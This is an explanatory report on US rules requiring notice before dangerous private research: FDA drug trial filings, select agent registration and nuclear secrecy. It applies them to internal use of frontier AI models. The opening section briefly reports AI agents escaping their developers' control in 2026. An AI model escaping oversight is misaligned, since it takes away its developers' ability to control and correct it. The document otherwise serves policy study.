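# Notifying government before dangerous private research: drug trials, pathogens, nuclear secrets and AI

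## Why governments ask to be told before dangerous work begins

A pre-use notice is a filing that must reach a government before anyone first uses a dangerous thing, even if nobody ever sells it. Most safety law applies later, when a product is on its way to customers, which is about when it could first hurt a stranger. Some research is dangerous well before then, and three bodies of US law cover such research inside private laboratories. A company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug in people, the Federal Select Agent Program registers laboratories that hold certain germs and toxins, and the Atomic Energy Act puts information about nuclear weapons and fissile material under secrecy as "Restricted Data". In 2025, California and New York imposed related duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models.

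### Danger before sale

Research can cause harm before it leads to a product on the market. A new drug can poison the first volunteers who take it. A pathogen in a laboratory freezer can infect a technician or be stolen. If a description of a cheaper way to enrich uranium (raise its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) got out, it could help a foreign government towards a bomb, even if nobody had built a plant. An AI model that only its developer's staff use can still run programs on machines connected to the outside world. In 2026, AI agents (software that works without constant human supervision) escaped their developers' control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

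The argument for early warning is strongest where the harm can't be undone. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, advises governments to reserve prior permission for high-risk activities, such as those where the harm would be significant and irreversible and the risk has to be managed before operations start. It also notes that inspection and enforcement typically come later, and by then a pathogen may have escaped from the lab.

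Biber and Ruhl (2016) point out in *The Permit Power Revisited* that requiring prior permission burdens small firms most, because much of the expense of getting a permit is the same for firms of any size, and that firms that already hold a permit can renew it cheaply. They also describe a benefit. An agency can add up the applications it collects to learn how widespread an activity is and where it takes place, so a filing can be useful even when the agency has no objection to it.

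### Four terms and an invented laboratory

Suppose a small chemical company is developing a gas that puts out fires in seconds but suffocates anyone who stays in the room. The company hopes to sell it in extinguishers. For now it has one cylinder, a sealed test chamber and six chemists.

The trigger is whatever makes a filing compulsory. Legislators could choose the first gram of gas, the first release in the chamber or the first sale, and their choice determines how early the government can find out. Existing triggers vary as widely. Under *Investigational New Drug Application* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, a drug tested only in laboratory animals is exempt, and filing becomes compulsory when someone plans to give it to people. Under the eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, possessing a listed germ is enough to require registration.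 The rule for new industrial chemicals falls between these two. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explain that a manufacturer who makes small quantities solely for research need not notify the Environmental Protection Agency, but must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance.

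The review window is the time a government has to object after a filing and before the work may start. If a company must file thirty days before starting work, the agency has thirty days to read the filing, ask questions and refuse. The FDA has a thirty-day window for drug trials under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). Some duties to notify have no window because the filing is due on the day of the work or afterwards, so the government learns of the work but has no chance to prevent it.

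Detection lag is the time it takes the government to learn of risky work or a harmful event. If the chamber leaks on 1 March and the agency first hears of it from a hospital on 1 June, the lag is three months. Notice given before the test removes the lag for the test but not for the leak, which needs a separate duty to report accidents.

Work is undeclared when someone should have notified the government of it or registered it and did not. If the chemists never write to the agency, the review period never starts, and the agency does not learn of the work until an inspector finds it, an employee reports it or an accident exposes it.

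### Five instruments

Under a notice rule, the company describes its planned test to the agency and waits for a set period. The test then goes ahead unless officials act to stop it.

Registration puts the company on a list. The company gives its address, the amount of gas it holds and the name of a person responsible for it, and updates the entry when any of these change. Inspectors then know where to go, although the entry need not describe any particular experiment.

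Under a licence rule, the company may not make or release the gas until the agency has examined its plans, chamber and staff and agreed in writing. The agency usually sets conditions, such as a limit on quantity, and can withdraw its agreement.

Product approval requires the company to satisfy the agency, before the first sale, that the extinguisher works and is safe enough. If this were the only rule, the six chemists could fill their chamber every day for ten years and the agency would have no reason to know they existed.

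Classification controls knowledge. The method of making the gas is secret, perhaps from the moment a chemist works it out, so the chemists cannot legally publish it, present it at a conference or describe it to a colleague who lacks clearance. But classification doesn't require anyone to file anything, so a company that kept the method secret could comply fully and remain unknown to the government.

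The FDA's investigational new drug application (IND) is also called a "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug" in the eCFR. Once the notice is in effect, the exemption lets the company ship an unapproved drug for its trial, but the company may not distribute the drug commercially until the FDA approves it.

The name a government gives an instrument is a poor guide to which kind it is. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US agencies, counts registrations, certificates and approvals as kinds of "license", as Biber and Ruhl point out. *Types of permissions*, from EPA Victoria, the environmental regulator of an Australian state, treats registration as the light option, for dry cleaners and others of low to moderate risk. In the United States, "registration" of a dangerous germ is much heavier and amounts to a licence. Under the eCFR rules, a laboratory may not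 hold the germ without a certificate, which is valid for one location and for specific germs and activities, and the laboratory may change none of these without approval. In the AI literature, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses "approval regulation" for a system that clears a product for development, production and marketing, which covers both the licence and the product approval in the gas example.

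A notice differs from a licence in what happens if the agency does nothing. Biber and Ruhl place permits on a line from activities that are "permitted until prohibited" to activities that are "prohibited until permitted", and a notice belongs near the permissive end. They argue that light forms of permit suit activities whose individual risks or benefits are small, and that case-by-case examination is worthwhile when the possible harm is high and well-chosen conditions can reduce it. By that reasoning, a bare notice looks weak for dangerous research. But an agency can strengthen it by requiring more information in the filing and keeping the power to halt the work, and a demanding notice then differs little from a licence.

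### Internal deployment

For AI, a rule triggered by release comes late because the developer may already be using the system internally. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that such a system is past the building stage and is performing tasks and generating value, although no customer has it.

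Leading developers routinely use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. The period has tended to shorten since GPT-4, but Delaney and colleagues think the gap between private and public models could widen again, because a company whose model speeds up its research has a reason to keep that model from competitors.

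Staff may also use a different version of an AI model from the one customers later get. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often internally run "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They can also give an internal system permissions that no outside user's copy would have, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and launching training runs.

The simplest reason release-based laws miss all this is how they define deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment does not cover a model the developer keeps in-house. The bill would also require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, but officials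 would have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials cannot demand the facts that would show a company falls under the law until they know that it does.

Releasing an AI model also produces evidence about it even when no law requires disclosure, because users report faults, researchers test the model and journalists write about it. Internal use produces none of this evidence. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which submit trial protocols before testing. Internal use may also have no clear starting point, because a model can gradually go from an experiment to something the whole company relies on, whereas the gas company starts when it opens the valve.

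Stix and colleagues are less pessimistic about the wording of the statutes. They examined more than twenty enacted and proposed texts from the United States and the European Union and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. The EU's AI Act, for instance, counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service. Their argument concerns what a court might accept, and they do not advocate a creative reading. California and New York removed some of the doubt by naming internal use in their 2025 laws, though the public reports that both require still depend on release to a third party. Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA. That month, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that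 would require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models.

### Questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare regimes as unlike one another as a drug filing and a secrecy law.

1. What starts the duty? The trigger may be an act, a possession, a quantity or a piece of knowledge, and a company can sometimes stop just short of it.
2. How long before or after the work does the government hear? A duty that falls before the work may give officials a review window. A duty that falls afterwards leaves a detection lag.
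3. Who may stop the work? An agency may have the power to do so by its own order, it may have to persuade a judge, or nobody may have the power at all.
4. How do breaches come to light? Inspectors find some. Employees, accidents, published papers and the companies themselves reveal others.
5. What do breaches cost? The price may be a warning letter, a fine, the loss of permission to work or a prison term.

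The parts of a notification rule depend on one another. Requiring early notice does little if officials cannot find undeclared work, and a long review period does not help if the duty to notify starts only after the dangerous step. The effect of a penalty also depends on how often it is imposed. If one breach in a hundred leads to a $1 million fine, the average fine is $10,000 per breach. That may be less than a month's delay would cost a company racing its competitors.

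The three American regimes are the usual comparisons for AI because each covers dangerous private work before anything is sold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) cites both the FDA's drug approval process and the Federal Select Agent Program, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as its precedent for restricting research. But the regimes work in different ways. The FDA receives notice of a planned trial, the select agent program licenses facilities to hold particular pathogens, and the Restricted Data rules apply even to people who have filed nothing.

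## The FDA's 30-day notice before a drug is first tested in people

American law bans shipping a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved it for sale. Companies need results from human trials to win approval, and they have to ship the drug to doctors to run those trials, so an investigational new drug application (IND) provides an exemption from the ban. Under federal regulations, the package must carry a warning that federal law limits the drug to investigational use. The sponsor (the person or organisation responsible for the trial) may not promote the drug as safe or effective or test the market for it, and needs the FDA's written permission before charging patients.

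A sponsor who never files has no exemption from the ban, so shipping the drug is itself illegal.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Until 1962, an exemption in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 let manufacturers send unapproved drugs to doctors for research without telling the FDA. Even an application to sell a drug took effect automatically after sixty days unless the agency objected.

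In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked for more evidence of safety, which stopped it from taking effect. Meanwhile Merrell gave more than two million tablets to more than a thousand American doctors as research material, and about 20,000 people took them. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The FDA had no list of the doctors who held tablets, because no rule had required Merrell to supply one.

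Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve each drug before sale, so a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had not objected. The amendments also let the agency attach conditions to the research exemption, and it issued its first IND rules in 1963. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, selling a drug became prohibited until permitted, while testing one became permitted until prohibited. In 1997 Congress wrote the thirty-day period for trials into the statute.

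### Why the FDA accepts a notice that takes effect by silence

An investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency tells the sponsor that the trial is on clinical hold. The FDA can also tell the sponsor to go ahead sooner.

The FDA defended this arrangement when it rewrote its IND rules in the 1980s. In its *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983), the agency reasoned that only 20 percent of the new chemical compounds tested under an IND ever reached a marketing application, so there was little point in holding the earliest studies to the standards of the last ones. It proposed to review first trials mainly for unreasonable risk to the volunteers and to leave the scientific design to the sponsor. It would examine the design later, once a drug looked as if it might reach the market.

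The final rule, the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), adopted this approach. The FDA expected it to encourage innovation and save sponsors a net $4.9 million a year, partly because the agency would put fewer studies on hold.

One commenter argued that the thirty days should start when the FDA's scientists received a filing, because it could spend much of that time getting from the agency's file room to them. The FDA refused, replying that thirty days from the agency's receipt was longstanding practice and that reviewers rarely found the time too short. When they did, it said, the sponsor had always agreed to wait. The system therefore depended partly on sponsors' goodwill, but they had good reason to cooperate, because the agency could order a hold if they refused and would later decide whether they could sell the drug.

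A sponsor needs the FDA's written authorisation, rather than just its silence, to start emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. The FDA must answer within thirty days.

### What a sponsor files

Drug trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 tests a drug in people for the first time, generally 20 to 80 of them, to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to test whether it works. Phase 3 may involve several thousand. An IND can cover one or more phases, and the amount of information it must contain grows with the phase, the drug's novelty and its known or suspected risks.

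Under the eCFR rules, a first filing for a new compound contains:

- a signed cover sheet that names the people responsible for monitoring the trial and its safety, and commits the sponsor to wait until the IND takes effect;
- a plan for the coming year, with the number of patients the sponsor expects to treat and any serious risks that the animal data suggest;
- a protocol (the detailed plan of a study) for each trial, with the doses, the rules for choosing patients, the monitoring, and the name and qualifications of each investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at a site;
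- a description of how the manufacturer makes the drug and checks its purity;
- the results of animal and test-tube studies, including full data tables for each toxicology study that is meant to show the trial is safe;
- a summary of any earlier human experience with the drug, and the reasons if any country has withdrawn it over safety or effectiveness.

The sponsor must also identify the people who evaluated the animal results and concluded that a human trial would be reasonably safe, and say where the laboratory records are kept. A sponsor with no office in the United States needs a representative there to countersign the application, which gives the agency someone within its jurisdiction.

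An institutional review board must also approve each study on ethical grounds and check that volunteers will receive enough information to consent. The board is a committee of scientists, doctors and lay people, usually attached to a hospital or university. The study cannot begin without the board's approval, even if the FDA raises no objection within its thirty days.

### Clinical holds

The FDA can use a clinical hold to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that has started. When it puts a proposed trial on hold, nobody may receive the drug. When it puts an ongoing trial on hold, the sponsor may not add new subjects, and patients already in the trial should stop taking the drug unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety.

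The FDA may put a Phase 1 trial on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators lack the right training, if the sponsor's briefing document for investigators is misleading or materially incomplete, or if the filing holds too little information to assess the risk. To protect access to trials, the FDA may also hold a study of a drug for a life-threatening disease if the sponsor's only reason for excluding men or women who could have children is that the drug might affect reproduction.

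The FDA can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous. It can do so simply because the filing gives reviewers too little information to judge by, so a thin filing is a risk for the sponsor.

In Phases 2 and 3 the FDA can also put a trial on hold if its design is clearly too weak to meet its stated aims. In the 1980s several companies objected that the agency should not stop a study over its scientific quality. The FDA answered that a useless study exposes people to risk for nothing, but it accepted a substantial burden of showing that a design flaw was critical. It also conceded that its narrower Phase 1 review might let through some poorly designed studies it would once have stopped.

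An FDA division director can order a hold by telephone, without going to court. The agency first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. It must explain any hold in writing within thirty days. In the 1980s, companies asked for 48 hours' warning before a hold, and asked that holds unrelated to safety not take effect until the sponsor had used up its appeals. The FDA declined both requests, arguing that the procedure had to be quick and informal because its reviewers had little time to decide whether a study should begin.

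Once a hold is in place, the FDA's silence no longer allows a trial to proceed. Since April 1999, the agency has had to answer within thirty days when a sponsor submits a complete response to the problems behind a hold, as FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999) confirmed. If the agency misses that deadline, the sponsor must still wait until the FDA tells it that the hold is over.

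### Duties after the trial starts

The thirty-day wait applies to the first filing. After that, the eCFR rules require the sponsor to send the FDA further notices, but the work can continue after most of them.

| Event | What the sponsor must do | Whether the trial can go on |
|---|---|---|
| First test of the drug in people | File the IND | Not until 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the FDA agrees sooner |
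| A new study under the same IND | Send the FDA the protocol and obtain the review board's approval | Yes, as soon as both steps are complete |
| A change that removes an immediate hazard to subjects | Make the change, then notify the FDA and the review board | Yes |
| A serious and unexpected reaction that evidence links to the drug | Report within 15 calendar days of deciding that it qualifies | Yes, unless the FDA orders a hold |
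| An unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that evidence links to the drug | Report within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information | Yes, unless the FDA orders a hold |
| Each anniversary of the IND taking effect | Send a progress report within 60 days | Yes |

A sponsor with an IND for a small Phase 1 trial can later add a much larger study. It must send the FDA the protocol, but there is no waiting period. The agency can still order a hold, but patients may already be taking the drug while it reviews the plan. Sponsors report minor changes to a Phase 1 study only in the annual report.

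The FDA first proposed that sponsors report a fatal or life-threatening reaction in writing within three working days. Companies complained that they could not assess a case so fast, and the 1987 rule gave them ten working days for the written report and three for a telephone call. Some had also asked the FDA to count the time only from when they had the essential facts or had decided that the drug was responsible. The FDA still counted from when the sponsor first received the information, because it feared that vital reports would come late.

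The seven-day deadline for reporting deaths still runs from when the sponsor first receives the information. The fifteen-day deadline starts later, when the sponsor decides that an event must be reported. The rules require sponsors to review safety information promptly, but a slow decision delays both the report and its deadline, and an outsider would have trouble noticing the delay.

Individual reports also don't show patterns. If one patient with heart disease dies during a trial of a heart drug, nobody may be able to tell whether the drug or the disease killed them. The annual report must therefore list every death, and everyone who dropped out after an adverse event, whether or not the sponsor blames the drug. The agency insisted on this in 1987 so that its reviewers could look at the cases together and notice if the rate was too high. Problems that show up only this way can take more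 than a year to detect.

### What the FDA does not see

The largest gap in what the FDA learns comes before the filing. Animal and test-tube work needs no IND, so chemists can synthesise a compound, test its toxicity in rats and abandon it without the FDA ever hearing of it. If the company goes on to a human trial, it submits the animal data then, as part of the case for safety. Officials therefore learn little about the compounds that companies drop earlier.

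For a drug regulator, this is a reasonable place to draw the line. The rules exist mainly to protect the people who take the drug, and until someone takes it there is nobody to protect. The same trigger would work badly for dangerous germs, which can escape and infect people before anyone plans a human trial. Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor must also report any animal or laboratory finding that suggests a significant risk to people, within the same fifteen days, even if somebody else made the finding.

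A study of a drug already on the market also needs no IND if it meets certain conditions. The company must not intend to use the results to change the drug's labelling or, for a prescription drug, its advertising, and the dose, the method of giving it and the choice of patients must not significantly raise the risk. The study still needs ethical review and informed consent, and nobody may use it to promote the drug for the use being studied. Doctors who prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose in ordinary practice do not have to file either. The sponsor usually judges first whether an exemption applies, although the FDA will advise anyone who asks.

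### How often the FDA objects, and the 2026 pilot

In 1983 the FDA received about 1,100 investigational new drug applications (INDs) a year, and in 90 percent of cases the research could proceed within thirty days. About a quarter came from companies that hoped to sell a drug, 45 percent from individual researchers, often at universities, and 30 percent from doctors who wanted an unapproved drug for their patients. Two FDA officials, Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, later counted about 1,400 filings to the agency's drug centre in fiscal year 2013, of which it put roughly 9 percent on hold. The two counts cover different sets of products, but both suggest that the agency stops about one filing in ten.

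The FDA kept the thirty-day window through 2025 and 2026 but has begun to change what happens before it opens. In June 2026 it published a request for comment, *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). The agency noted that China had overtaken the United States in its share of Phase 1 trials in 2021, and it wanted to shorten the time from identifying a drug to first giving it to a person. Under the proposal, a sponsor works with a "qualified research institution", such as an academic hospital or a contract research company, which reviews each part of the filing as the sponsor finishes it. The sponsor sends the parts to the FDA one at a time. The thirty-day clock starts when the last part arrives, and because officials have already read the others, they may be able to clear the trial before the thirty days are up.

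FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* concluded that the pilot focuses more on what comes before the thirty-day review than on speeding up the review itself. As a side effect, the FDA will get earlier notice from companies that join, because it will read their animal data before they formally file. Participation is voluntary, so the pilot gives the agency no new information about companies that stay out. The FDA has since launched the pilot and given sponsors until 30 October 2026 to ask to take part.

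Outside review was already controversial in 1983, when the FDA considered letting private boards review first trials in its place. Supporters thought outside experts would concentrate on patient safety and save the government money. Opponents replied that reviews were already quick, that sponsors would shop around for lenient boards, and that a board could hardly be independent if its host institution depended on the sponsor's grants. The 2026 pilot avoids part of the problem because the institutions only advise and the FDA makes every decision, including whether to put a trial on hold. But the agency expects sponsors to pay the institutions directly once the pilot ends, and it has asked the public how the reviewers can stay objective.

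The FDA may also make a larger change. Its budget submission for fiscal year 2027 proposes a faster, risk-based alternative to the IND for certain Phase 1 trials, according to the law firm Akin Gump's note on the pilot, *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026).

### How the FDA enforces the notice

The clinical hold is the FDA's quickest tool, but the agency can also terminate an IND, which obliges the sponsor to end every trial under it and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. The grounds include false statements in the filing, trials that differ substantially from the protocol, and failure to report serious reactions promptly. Termination normally takes longer because the FDA first proposes it and gives the sponsor thirty days to answer, and a hearing may follow. If a trial poses an immediate and substantial danger to people's health, the agency can terminate the IND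 first and hold the hearing afterwards.

FDA inspectors can examine the records of sponsors and investigators. An investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules can lose the right to receive experimental drugs. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges under the 1938 Act. Shipping an unapproved drug without an exemption is a crime even if the shipper did not know it was illegal. The maximum sentence is one year in prison for a first offence, or three years for someone who intended to defraud or mislead.

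Nearly all these tools work best on trials the FDA already knows about. It can order a hold on a study it has on file, and its inspectors can compare a hospital's records with a protocol it has received.

Most commercial sponsors file an IND because they want to sell the drug. Human trials are expensive, and a company pays for them to obtain evidence that the FDA will accept. Running a trial in secret undermines that evidence. If the company later files an IND for the same drug, it must summarise all the earlier human experience it knows of. It must then either disclose the undeclared trial or leave it out, and a material omission is a ground for terminating the IND. The FDA will also judge the marketing application, perhaps years later, so the company has good reason to stay on good terms with it.

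This incentive is much weaker for people who have nothing to sell. A university scientist may use a drug to study how the body works and never apply to market it. In 1983 individual researchers submitted more INDs than companies did, so this weakness affects a large part of the system. The following cases involve three different failures: a researcher who filed nothing, a team that filed but then reported late, and a scientist who worked in hotel rooms and abroad.

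### Hexamethonium at Johns Hopkins, 2001

Alkis Togias, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, was studying how healthy lungs keep their airways open. He asked volunteers to inhale hexamethonium, a chemical that blocks certain nerve signals. Doctors had once used it to treat high blood pressure, but the FDA had withdrawn its approval in the 1970s and had never approved it for inhalation. The university's review board approved the study, but Togias did not file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA.

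Since hexamethonium was no longer on the market, the exemption for marketed drugs could not apply. The rules' definition of a clinical investigation also covers the study, because it includes any experiment that gives a drug to a human subject, whether or not anyone hopes to sell the drug.

The first volunteer developed a cough and shortness of breath, but the study went on. The third volunteer was Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked as a technician at the university's asthma centre. She inhaled the chemical on 4 May 2001, fell ill within a day or so and died of lung failure on 2 June. The FDA had received no notice of the study and learned of it only because of her death, about a month after her dose and longer after the first volunteer's. Another federal agency, the National Institutes of Health, had funded the research.

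It is uncertain whether an IND would have saved her. Togias's literature search missed papers from the 1950s that linked hexamethonium to lung damage, and an FDA reviewer might have missed them too. But the filing would have had to include toxicology data relevant to inhaling the chemical, and the FDA could have put the study on hold for lacking them.

The heaviest penalty came from outside the FDA. In July 2001 the federal Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees government-funded research, suspended nearly all of Johns Hopkins's federally funded studies on human subjects. It began to lift the suspension within days, after the university agreed to conditions. The suspension affected hundreds of researchers who had no part in the study, which gave the whole university a reason to check for missing INDs. The university later settled with Roche's family.

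### Late safety reports in the Gelsinger trial, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. He joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, in which doctors used a weakened virus to carry a working gene into the liver. They gave him the infusion on 13 September 1999, and he died four days later after a massive immune reaction.

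This team had filed its notice, and the FDA had the protocol and had reviewed the trial. The researchers also reported the death promptly. But inspectors found in the records that earlier patients had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the protocol required the team to stop and consult the agency before treating anyone else. The team had not told the FDA promptly and had gone on to treat more patients. By January 2000 the FDA had put every human trial at the university's gene therapy institute on hold.

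The FDA therefore learned of Gelsinger's death very quickly, but took months to learn of the warning signs before it. An inspector could have found the earlier reactions in the patients' files at any time, but none looked until after he had died. The case shows a limit of the thirty-day review, because the most important information did not yet exist when the FDA let the trial begin. From then on the agency depended on the researchers to recognise and report bad signs, even though reporting them would have interrupted their work.

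The National Institutes of Health, which had its own reporting rule for gene therapy, then asked researchers across the country about trials that used the same type of virus. The researchers described 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported to the institutes as the rule required. This suggests that late or missing reports were common in the field, though the figure does not measure compliance with the FDA's separate rule.

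In February 2005, more than five years after the death, the Justice Department announced a civil settlement in which the University of Pennsylvania paid about $517,000 and Children's National Medical Center in Washington, a partner in the trial, paid about $515,000. The government alleged that researchers had made false statements to the FDA and others, but the settlement included no admission of wrongdoing. James Wilson, who led the institute, accepted limits on his role in human trials until 2010.

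### William Halford's herpes vaccine, 2013 to 2017

William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, believed that a live, weakened herpes virus could work as both a vaccine and a treatment. In 2013 he injected several people who had herpes with his own preparation, some of them in hotel rooms near his laboratory. He had no IND and no approval from a review board. In 2016 Rational Vaccines, a company he had co-founded, ran a trial with 20 volunteers on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, also without an IND or a review board's approval.

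Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, reported on the St Kitts trial in August 2017, a lag of more than a year, and on the Illinois injections that November, a lag of about four years. The FDA may have heard something earlier from participants, some of whom complained of side effects. No routine FDA check uncovered the injections, and it is hard to see which one could have, since Halford had made the vaccine himself and had no trial on file to inspect.

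Moving the trial abroad made the FDA's authority less clear but did not remove it. The rules have separate provisions for exporting experimental drugs and for foreign trials without an IND, and the agency can accept results from such trials if they meet its standards for ethics and quality. A trial with no ethical review would have struggled to meet those standards. The need for marketing approval should therefore have discouraged Halford's company, Rational Vaccines, but approval was years away and the company could attract investors sooner. A group that included the billionaire Peter Thiel invested in 2017, after the St Kitts trial had ended.

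Halford, who had given the injections, died of cancer in June 2017, two months before the first report appeared. Participants sued the company in 2018, and Kaiser Health News reported in April of that year that the FDA had opened a criminal investigation into the vaccine research.

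## Registering laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program learns of risky work earlier than the FDA does, because a laboratory that wants plague bacteria must register before receiving any, whatever it plans to do with them. Select agents are the germs and toxins on a federal list. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulate them jointly, with the CDC covering threats to people and APHIS covering threats to livestock and crops.

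### How the rules came to cover possession

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist who belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes in Maryland. His paperwork suggested that he ran a laboratory. When he telephoned to complain about slow delivery, the staff became suspicious and alerted the authorities. Investigators found the vials in his car. Owning plague bacteria was legal at the time, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over how he obtained them. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation.

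Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which told the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins and control their transfer. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC before they sent or received anything on the list. But a laboratory that already held anthrax bacteria and never shipped them did not have to register, so the government had records of transfers but not of the stocks laboratories held.

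In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium, and they spent years collecting samples to trace the strain. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

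The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the rules on transferring listed agents to cover possessing and using them. It gave anyone who already held a listed agent ninety days to notify the government. According to the select agent program, it began in 2003, when the new regulations took effect.

### The list and its review

The list had nearly seventy entries at the end of 2024, including the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, the poison ricin, and a bacterium that wilts crops. About half of the registered laboratories hold at least one "Tier 1" agent, the category with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties.

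The 2002 Act sets the criteria for listing. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) explains that, for human diseases, officials must consider how exposure affects health, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. For animal and plant diseases, they must also consider the effect on farm production and markets. Since 2018 they have had to consider whether listing would hinder research on the disease more than the risk justifies, according to APHIS's proposed rule *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024).

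Congress requires the agencies to review the list every two years, but the most recent review took almost five. The CDC asked for comments in March 2020, and its advisory committee met seven times that year. The agency proposed changes in January 2024 and published the final list that December, and it took effect in January 2025. The main change removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mostly infect livestock but can cause a long, feverish illness in people. Of the 335 comments the CDC received, 325 favoured dropping at least one of the three. APHIS argued that modern farming practices made a large outbreak unlikely. Laboratories had registered these species with the CDC more often than any other agents, so dropping them removed much ordinary research from the program.

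The agencies can list a germ without waiting for a review. In November 2021 the CDC added hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19 to the list, with immediate effect and before taking public comments. But between reviews, a newly discovered or newly made germ stays outside the rules unless officials notice it and decide to list it.

### Registration and approval of new work

To register, an organisation submits a form that names the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms they will use and the work they will do. It must also appoint a "responsible official", who answers to the government for compliance. Inspectors then visit to check the laboratory and the information on the form. The organisation may acquire the agents only after it has met every requirement and received a certificate, which it must renew at least every three years.

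Unlike a drug sponsor, a laboratory that hears nothing from the government must keep waiting, sometimes for years, because the rules set no period after which silence counts as consent. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 15 new applications under review that year, 12 of them from earlier years, including two from 2019. The program approved seven during the year, including one of the two from 2019. The report doesn't explain the delays, but some may have occurred because applicants were still building their laboratories.

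Everyone must pass a security risk assessment before getting access to an agent. The FBI checks electronic records for legal grounds to bar the person, which include a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use and unlawful presence in the country. An approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people had one at the end of 2024. The FBI identified 18 applicants that year as barred, seven of them for being in the country unlawfully. Four people appealed and none succeeded.

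A records check of this kind finds only what is already on record. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the anthrax letters came from a scientist who was authorized to work in the laboratory. Since 2012, laboratories with Tier 1 agents have also had to assess each person's suitability before granting access, and to keep watching for signs of trouble afterwards.

Registered laboratories also need approval to change the work their certificates cover, and the program approved 960 such amendments in 2024. More than half changed the description of an existing line of research, and 126 added a new one. This approval requirement is the closest equivalent to the notice the FDA requires before a trial. It is stricter than the rule for adding a study to an existing IND, because the laboratory must wait for a decision.

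Some experiments need a separate approval even in a laboratory with a valid certificate. The rules define three types of "restricted experiment":

- making a select agent resistant to a drug, when it does not acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control (for plant diseases, resistance to chemicals counts too);
- making DNA that carries the genes for an extremely potent toxin, which at present means only botulinum toxin;
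- deliberately adding the genes that make the SARS virus dangerous to the COVID-19 virus, or the reverse.

The program received two such requests in 2024, both to produce versions of botulinum toxin, and approved both. None of the three types covers making a listed germ more contagious. A registered laboratory would still have to describe that work in its research objectives and have the description approved, but the rules do not require any extra review of it.

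### Transfers, accidents and chance finds

The figures for 2024 show how often each kind of filing reaches the program.

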